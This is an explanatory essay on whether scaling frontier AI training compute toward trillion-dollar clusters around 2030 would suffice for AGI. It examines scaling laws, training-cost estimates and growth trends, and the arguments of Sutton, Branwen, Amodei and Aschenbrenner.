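# Whether scaling training compute to trillion-dollar runs is enough to reach AGI

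## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system with roughly the range of mental abilities that people have. The companies trying to build it mostly train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, using more and more computing power. The cost of the largest training runs rises severalfold a year, and some forecasters expect trillion-dollar computing clusters around 2030. Forecasters disagree about whether training on that scale would be enough to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published by RAND, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". The survey is useful for learning who believes what, but it is weaker as evidence in its own right because language models drafted most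 of the text, which the researchers then checked.

If scaling is enough, the date of AGI depends largely on money, chips and electric power, all of which outsiders can track. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Outsiders can therefore already see some of the capacity of 2028 under construction. If scaling is not enough, the date depends on discoveries, which nobody can schedule. They might come next year from a small group with little computing power, or they might take forty years.

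### How developers train a large model

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any input, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. Its average error is called the loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

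In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Bengio and colleagues report that much of the recent gain in ability has come from this later training and from letting finished models reason at length before they answer. Larger pretraining runs still help. "Training compute" means all the arithmetic done in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

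The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule for counting it that most of the field still uses. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. Pretraining compute is therefore about

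C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute under the rule is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within about 2% of the intended budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

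The rule is still an approximation. It ignores computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Researchers have also counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. The rule also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model must write out attempts before it can learn from them.

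### What a scaling law claims

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict the loss of a bigger one. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of model size, data or compute, so long as the other factors were not holding it back. Doubling the parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%. Some of these trends ran across more than seven orders of magnitude, that is, seven factors of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained over 400 models and proposed a formula that many researchers have used since:

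L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable.

The claim is that if the method and the kind of data stay the same and parameters and tokens increase together, the loss will fall by a predictable amount. There is good evidence that this can hold beyond the range of models used to fit the formula, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to predict that a much smaller model trained on far more data would make better use of the compute budget for Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model. They then trained Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times as much text, and it did better than Gopher across a wide range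 of tests.

However, the formula has no term for ability. It gives an average error over a large body of text, most of which has nothing to do with whether a proof is valid or a business plan is sound. Scaling laws can also predict test results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a curve relating compute to how often a model solves a benchmark's problems within a given number of attempts. But each such curve is fitted to one benchmark and is little help in predicting performance on work for which nobody has written a test.

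The word "law" also overstates how settled these formulas are. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written from a physics perspective, warn that the exponents can change with the preparation of the data and the way the network learns, and that the shape of the formula may itself be an artefact of how researchers fit it. Earlier disagreements give some support to this caution. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a little over three times, and traced part of the difference to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run. The popular rule that came out of the later work, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large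 Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may do better to train a smaller one for much longer.

The constants in a scaling law describe one training method. A better method has a different curve, and the law does not predict when anyone will find one.

### Three readings of "enough"

People who say scaling is enough can mean at least three things, and much of the argument is confused because they do not say which.

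Taken literally, **compute alone** means keeping today's methods fixed and increasing only the compute. This is the easiest version of the claim to attack, but nobody intends to do it, since no laboratory would stop its researchers from improving their methods.

**Compute with ordinary algorithmic progress** assumes that methods keep improving at about their recent rate. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by between 16 and about 1,300, on top of any increase from hardware. This assumption is closer than compute alone to what most advocates of scaling believe. Sarma and colleagues describe the optimistic position as allowing for better training techniques, tools around the model and small improvements to its architecture.

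The line between an ordinary improvement and a new method is disputed. Sarma and colleagues place researchers who expect "targeted" innovations to close the gap in the sceptical camp, but some of them may disagree with the optimists mainly about what to call the same work. One workable rule is to count an improvement as ordinary if it gives the same ability for less compute, and as a new method if it gives an ability that no affordable amount of compute would have given before. The distinction is blurry in practice, and training models to reason at length is close to a borderline case.

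**Compute as an input to research.** On this reading, a huge cluster matters because AI systems running on it can help find whatever methods are missing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a loop in which systems that are good at coding and research produce the next generation of models. This fits how companies already use their machines. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of their compute spending goes to research and development, and the run that produces a released model is only one of several uses.

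Someone can consistently accept this last claim and reject the claim about compute alone. Suppose an engineer thinks that present methods will never produce a model that learns on the job, as a new employee does over the first few months. She thinks a thousand times more training would produce a system that starts out knowing more but still learns nothing from its work. But she also thinks this system would be excellent at proposing changes to training algorithms, writing the code and running ten thousand small experiments, and that one of those experiments would reveal the missing method. She therefore expects the trillion-dollar cluster to lead to AGI, even though she expects every model trained with present methods to fall short of it.

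Showing that larger models still cannot learn on the job would refute the claim that compute alone is enough, but it would not count against her forecast. To change her mind, a critic would have to show that AI systems do not speed up the search for new methods, or speed up only the easy parts. Some sceptics do doubt that AI can help in this way. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would, because the breakthroughs require conceptual leaps that such systems do not reliably make.

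### What counts as AGI

The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the field still lacks a clear way to say how far off AGI is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of that gap is the time it takes to deploy the ability once it exists, but the wording of the question also had a strong effect on the answers.

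One definition of AGI is a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI research. Scaling seems most likely to reach AGI under this definition, because much of the research is code and experiments with measurable results, which reinforcement learning can reward automatically. But the definition also mostly removes the engineer's distinction, since a system that could find the missing methods by itself would already qualify as AGI.

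Doing all remote work is harder. It includes law, management, teaching and sales, where feedback is slow and good results are hard to score, as well as long projects in which people learn a great deal that nobody wrote down. Beating the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation is a stricter standard still. Covering every occupation adds as much difficulty as the percentile does, because one persistent weakness can delay meeting the standard, however well the system does elsewhere.

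*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines general intelligence as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores it across ten domains using adapted human psychological tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The total rose quickly, but scores were very uneven across domains, with a critical deficit in storing long-term memories. Extrapolating the total therefore leaves open whether scale improves the weakest domain at all.

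From here on, AGI means a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that a skilled person can do remotely. This definition excludes robotics, allows for a few odd failures, and doesn't require the system to match the best people in the world. AGI is reached when the first such system exists, even if it exists only inside one company. Its spread through the economy could come much later.

### Two measures and three positions

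The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of progress that recurs in the debate, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, which makes it possible to track the best models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has recently risen by 14 points a year, but there is no agreed score that corresponds to AGI.

The testing organisation METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a human professional. The tasks are mainly well-specified software work, and Bengio and colleagues caution that they leave out many of the complications of real projects, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

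The first position is that scaling will be enough, which in practice nearly always means scaling together with ordinary progress or with AI systems that help in the research. The second is that present methods cannot reach AGI at any scale because they lack something essential, such as a model of how the world works. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued this about language models. The third is that spending will stop growing before AGI arrives, because the returns disappoint investors or because chips, power or data run short. People can hold this third position whatever they think a larger run would have achieved.

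## What frontier training runs cost and how fast the cost is growing

Developers almost never publish what a training run cost, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates based on the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this method.

### How to estimate the cost of a run

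A developer who buys chips for a training run still owns them when the run ends. They are worth less by then, mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Run cost counts that loss of value, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value as fast as chips improve, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a $10,000 chip is worth about $7,200 after twelve months. Their formula for the hardware part is roughly

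run cost ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

where V is the value of one chip at the start of the run (with its share of the server and the networking), H is the total number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. Suppose a developer trains for 100 days on 10,000 new chips worth $40,000 each. The hardware costs $400 million, but the run uses up only about $35 million of it.

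For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the same method gives a run cost of $40 million on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. Across the models in the study, the hardware's purchase price was 10 to 100 times the run cost, depending on how long the run lasted and how old the chips were when it started. On average, 44% of the run cost went to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the links between servers and 9% to energy.

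A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the cloud rental price. Cottier and colleagues found that this gives figures about twice as high, and they think it overstates the cost for large developers, who own their hardware or negotiate private deals. Neither method includes staff. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the team also estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that total, including their equity, while hardware accounted for 47% to 64% and energy for at most 6%. The staff figures are uncertain because the team had to guess how much of each listed contributor's time went into the model. Still, based on these estimates, producing a frontier model appears to cost at least twice as much as the training run alone.

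The least certain inputs to a cost estimate are usually the number of chips and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024), a run of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. The true uncertainty is narrower because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but a run-cost estimate for a closed model can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

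### Two growth rates

The cost of frontier runs, calculated by the depreciation method, grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x). The sample was 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Cottier and colleagues projected from this rate that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The rate is nearly 3x without the models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices the team had to infer because Google had never sold them.

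More recent figures are higher. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020, that training cost had grown 3.5x a year, and that chip performance per dollar had improved 1.49x a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since a developer who wants five times the compute and gets 1.49 times as much per dollar must spend 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times as much. But this is a weak test, because the periods differ and Epoch AI's range for compute growth is 4x to 6x, which would allow cost growth anywhere from 2.7x to 4x.

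Epoch AI also publishes a list of run costs for individual models since 2016, and it still gives a growth rate of 2.4x a year for that list. The gap probably comes from the choice of models. The list goes back further and includes image and game systems, some of which cost very little, whereas the 5x figure for compute follows the largest language models since 2020. The record cost rose from about $2 million for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about $500 million for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. That is a 250-fold rise in just over five years, or 2.9x a year, which is between the two published rates.

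Grok 4 is the best starting point for projecting future costs. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Pricing the hours at about $2 each gives $490 million, as does adding up depreciation and power. The two methods agree on the price of a chip-hour, but that doesn't confirm the number of hours, which rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

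Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest training run for which Epoch AI has a compute figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. In July 2026 that cost was roughly ten times GPT-4's, about the same as after Grok 4 a year earlier. For the closed frontier models of 2026, the public compute figures are outsiders' guesses based on the chips and power the developers might have had. If compute had kept growing at 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With cost growing at 3.5x a year, it would have cost between $2 billion and $3 billion, but nobody outside the companies can say whether such a run took place.

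### What people mean by a trillion-dollar run

"Trillion-dollar run" can refer to the cost of the cluster, the cost of the run itself, or everything a company spends on compute, and these amounts differ by more than a factor of ten.

Most forecasts estimate the purchase price of the cluster, meaning its machines and buildings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this measure in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that somebody has to build one of the world's largest clusters before anyone can train on it, and that the developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. The $100 million often quoted for GPT-4 leaves this out because it is the estimated cost of renting the chips for three months, and nobody can rent a cluster that large for three months.

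The run cost on such a cluster is much smaller. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a model by the consultancy McKinsey in which owners replace AI chips every four years. If the whole cluster lasts four years, a run of 100 days takes up 100 of its 1,461 days, and

$1 trillion × 100 / 1,461 ≈ $70 billion.

Buildings last longer than chips, so this estimate is slightly too high in that respect, but it also leaves out electricity and the cost of capital. A fuller calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including hardware, power, staff and financing. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an up-front capital cost of $38 billion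 per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts, and 100 days on 26 gigawatts would cost between $50 billion and $94 billion, depending on how long the equipment lasts.

If a 100-day training run uses up about 7% of its cluster's value, a run of that length costing $1 trillion would need a cluster worth about $15 trillion.

Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has disclosed company-wide purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, close to a trillion dollars and nearly all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites two lower, earlier totals. Reuters had reported at least $518 billion over a decade, and MarketWatch had estimated up to $807 billion by including spending that was possible but not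 promised. The October version of the filing placed some of the committed spending before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Money on this schedule will pay for several generations of hardware, much of which will never train a frontier model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that up to 27% went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Final training runs used a minority of R&D compute at the three companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison. Annual spending is also far below the headline totals. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip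 Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### The trillion-dollar cluster and today's largest data centre

In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and he extended that trend from the GPT-4 cluster to the end of the decade. He called the results rough. He also used the trend in his argument that AGI was near, but readers can judge the table separately from that argument.

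| Year | H100-equivalents | Cluster cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 megawatts |
| about 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 megawatts |
| about 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 gigawatt |
| about 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 gigawatts |
| about 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 gigawatts |

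The power column assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Its last entry is more than 20% of US electricity production at the time he wrote.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was close. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI describes today's largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost of such a site also matches his forecast.

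The 2028 row looks harder to meet. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, a little over a third of the figure in the table. A developer can link several sites for one run, so a run isn't limited to the capacity of the largest site. But meeting the table's figures would require capacity to grow tenfold every two years, or double about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a record of one gigawatt in late 2026 would grow to 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in spring 2032.

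At $38 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion, nearly four times Aschenbrenner's round figure of $1 trillion. That $1 trillion would buy the 26 gigawatts worked out above, and a site that doubles every ten months would reach that size in the second half of 2030. An older trend gives nearly the same date. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of training hardware was growing 2.5x a year, and at that rate GPT-4's $800 million would grow to $1 trillion around the end of 2030. So "around 2030" is a fair reading of the trends for a trillion-dollar cluster, although the trends may not hold and the cluster would draw about a quarter of the power that Aschenbrenner expected.

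A trillion-dollar cluster might still hold as many H100-equivalents as Aschenbrenner expected. At Colossus 2's capacity per gigawatt, 26 gigawatts would hold about 40 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49x a year, and the rest of the data centre gets cheaper at the same rate, $1 trillion would buy 100 million after a little over two years. Both conditions are doubtful. Electrical transformers and concrete don't improve as chips do, and chip gains are uneven. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Aschenbrenner also expected such gains to slow. Even so, 100 million H100-equivalents for $1 trillion in 2030 is a reasonable working figure.

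### From dollars to FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have long used for training. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% of the theoretical speed is a common assumption. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Therefore

100 million chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

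A run on the trillion-dollar cluster would use about 700 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, so the run would amount to roughly two more 24-fold increases.

The estimate could be off by a factor of two or three either way. Training in an 8-bit format doubles the speed of an H100, which would give about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With only 40 million H100-equivalents, the number that $1 trillion buys at today's prices, the 16-bit figure falls to 1.4 × 10²⁹. The 40% utilization is an assumption carried over from much smaller clusters, because nobody has yet tried to train a single model on 100 million chips.

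Another approach estimates training compute from the electric power that one developer could spare for one pretraining run. The results are informed guesses, because developers don't publish how much power they give to a run or the plans behind that choice. Assuming three months of pretraining at 40% of theoretical speed in an 8-bit format, a 2026 model trained on 300 megawatts of H100s would get about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a 2028 model trained on 3 gigawatts of Blackwell chips would get about 2 × 10²⁸. By 2031, a run would get about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if a leading developer had about 40 gigawatts in total and used 11 of them for it. The 2031 estimate also requires guessing the speed of chips that Nvidia has not yet released.

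If these guesses are right, compute will grow about 4x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year after that. The 2031 run would use 440 times as much compute as Grok 4, on a cluster worth perhaps $400 billion at today's cost per gigawatt. The run comes within a factor of two of the figure for the trillion-dollar cluster, at about the same time.

Both are far below what the recent trend would give. If training compute kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, a run in mid-2031 would use nearly 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Completing it in 100 days would take more than twenty clusters of 100 million H100-equivalents each. Chips are not improving nearly fast enough to make up the difference. Either spending on a single run will go well beyond the price of a trillion-dollar cluster within five years, or the growth of training compute will slow.

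### How long a run can last

Developers also get more out of the same machines by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language-model runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Run length has an economic limit, because a developer commits to the chips and methods available when the run starts. A rival who starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model.

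A simple version of the trade-off goes as follows. Fix the date on which the run must end, and let it last T years. The useful compute is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

where g is the rate at which chips and methods together improve. The first factor rewards a longer run and the second penalises an early start. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is worth 3x a year and cheaper hardware 1.35x, or about 4x together, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months.

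The best run length depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. If methods improve only 2x a year, the best run lasts about a year, and at 6x it lasts less than six months. The model also overstates how much developers commit to when they start a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through, and they may be able to adopt some new methods too. So nine months is roughly where longer runs stop being attractive, not a hard limit.

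If the trend in run length has continued, developers will reach that region around May 2027, with a confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, all growth in compute has to come from more chips or better ones. Unless developers expand their clusters faster, losing the 1.4x a year that longer runs have contributed would slow the growth of training compute from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and the growth of run cost from 3.5x to 2.5x.

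Training on the trillion-dollar cluster for nine months instead of 100 days would take about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost nearly $190 billion. During that time, the developer could not use the cluster to serve customers or run experiments.

### When a run could cost a trillion dollars

Grok 4 (July 2025) cost $490 million to train, and a $1 trillion run would cost about 2,000 times as much. The table shows when the cost of a run would reach $1 trillion, and when it would reach $70 billion, the cost of 100 days on a trillion-dollar cluster.

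| Growth in run cost | Reaches $70 billion | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x a year | mid-2029 | August 2031 |
| 2.9x a year (record-holders since GPT-3) | early 2030 | 2032 |
| 2.4x a year | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

If growth drops from 3.5x to 2.5x in May 2027 because runs stop getting longer, the trillion-dollar date moves to early 2033.

The dates in the last column are much less believable than those in the middle one, because they extend the trend over 2,000-fold growth when the past five years have seen only 250-fold. The final run would also need about $15 trillion of hardware if it lasted 100 days, or more than $5 trillion if it lasted nine months. Whether anyone could raise even the first trillion, or find the electricity, is a separate dispute. The middle column requires growth of about 140-fold, which is less than the field has managed since GPT-3. Like the trends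 in cluster size and hardware purchases, it points to 2029 to 2031. A forecast of a trillion-dollar run around 2030 therefore makes sense only if the trillion is the price of the cluster, and "trillion-dollar run" has that meaning below.

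## The case that scaling will be enough

People who think scaling will be enough argue mostly from a track record. Researchers have said many times that computers would need some special insight to do a task, and then a fairly simple program with far more computing power has done it. The argument began as an observation about the history of AI and has since become a numerical forecast with dates, some of which have passed.

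### The historical pattern

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation work best in the end, by a large margin (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. Most computer-chess researchers tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.

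These cases are good evidence against hand-built knowledge but weaker evidence that compute alone is enough, because somebody always had to find a method that could use the extra computation. Massive search won at chess, but at Go, learning from self-play also mattered. Sutton named search and learning as the methods that seem to scale without limit, and did not mention language models. He also assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper, whereas today's growth in compute depends much more on rising spending.

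### Why predicting text might produce intelligence

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 supported the "strong scaling hypothesis". This hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same design, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

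Branwen's explanation starts from what a model still has to learn as its loss falls. He measures loss in bits per character, roughly the information a model lacks about the next letter. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, models must learn harder skills for tiny reductions in loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, for instance, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between models and people contains everything the models still got wrong, such as cause and effect, or who is still alive in a story.

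A large network could in principle memorise its data instead of learning general procedures. Branwen argues that memorising helps only early in training. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the general procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them.

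Scaling laws don't explain why lower loss should bring ability. Branwen's explanation is that a perfect predictor of human text would have to understand what people write about, but this doesn't establish how much compute a model needs to get close to perfect. Branwen admits this. He calls the reasoning "logically impeccable" but says it didn't convince him until he saw GPT-3's results, because the model might have needed more text than exists, or far more compute than anyone could build. He estimated that up to a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by roughly another 30%, but said he didn't know what abilities that would bring.

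He also described a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one and that each part then scales. Developments since then fall somewhere between the two hypotheses. In 2020 Branwen asked whether people would soon be calmly discussing models trained on text, images and video that also learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". He anticipated this well, but reinforcement learning on that scale adds to the simple recipe that had impressed him.

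### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei wrote down his version of the scaling hypothesis, the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in 2017. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his hypothesis had not changed. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of factors: raw compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. Under this hypothesis, broad data and a good objective have to grow along with compute, so compute alone isn't enough.

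Amodei says that reinforcement learning now behaves as pretraining did, and that performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like those for pretraining. Some companies have published curves for contest mathematics, but for the other tasks outsiders mostly have to rely on the word of Amodei, whose company sells the models.

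It also matters whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything beyond the tasks they train on. Amodei expects it to do so as companies move from contests to coding and then to many other kinds of work, because pretraining followed a similar path. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and its gains carried over poorly to other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. If Amodei is right, models should improve at jobs for which nobody built a training task. The analogy is suggestive, but GPT-2's developers could collect existing text on nearly every subject from the web, whereas somebody has to build each new training task.

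Patel also raised an objection with Amodei that he loosely attributed to Sutton, who doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special training environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people do not. He suggested that pretraining is somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution that shaped the brain, and guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts well to whatever is in its context. This is a reasonable explanation of why training costs so much, but it is less helpful in answering the engineer's earlier worry that models don't learn on the job.

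Amodei's other recent statements are just as confident. In a January 2026 essay, as summarised by Semafor, he said that powerful AI could be two years away and that, judging by current improvement, AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*.

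Amodei is more cautious about buying compute. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), also from The Decoder, he says he won't buy $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue then came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion. He still expects systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners within a few years, evidently without a purchase of that size, but he is worried about how fast new abilities turn into revenue.

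### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

Aschenbrenner turned the scaling hypothesis into a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The argument has five steps:

1. Each order of magnitude of effective compute has reliably made models more able.
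2. Going from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 took 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
3. Another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 5, will arrive by the end of 2027.
4. Most of the faults that remain are removable. He calls removing them "unhobbling".
5. A second jump of the same size could therefore reach AGI.

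Only about half of the growth Aschenbrenner expected comes from physical compute. He thought bigger clusters would very likely add two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 and could plausibly add three. He expected algorithms to add another one to three, most likely two. He also expected gains from unhobbling, which he did not try to put on the same scale. Physical compute made up a larger share of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when raw compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 and algorithms added only one or two orders of magnitude.

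In a note beside its table of future clusters, Situational Awareness estimates that AGI will probably require a cluster costing about $100 billion "or less". In that forecast, the trillion-dollar cluster is for training and running superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder than expected. At today's prices, $100 billion buys about 2.6 gigawatts, and on the recent trend a single site will reach that size around the start of 2028.

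### Does more compute reliably add ability?

The best example supporting the claim that scaling will be enough is MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," the paper that introduced it, said that simply enlarging models would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Models reached 50% within about a year and later passed 90%.

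However, Situational Awareness notes that Minerva, the Google model that reached 50%, did so by taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Aschenbrenner also credits chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps, with improving performance on mathematics as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute would. So the benchmark's creators were badly wrong about the timing but arguably right that the field needed new methods. Those methods took little effort or time to find, so they roughly fit what people mean by ordinary progress.

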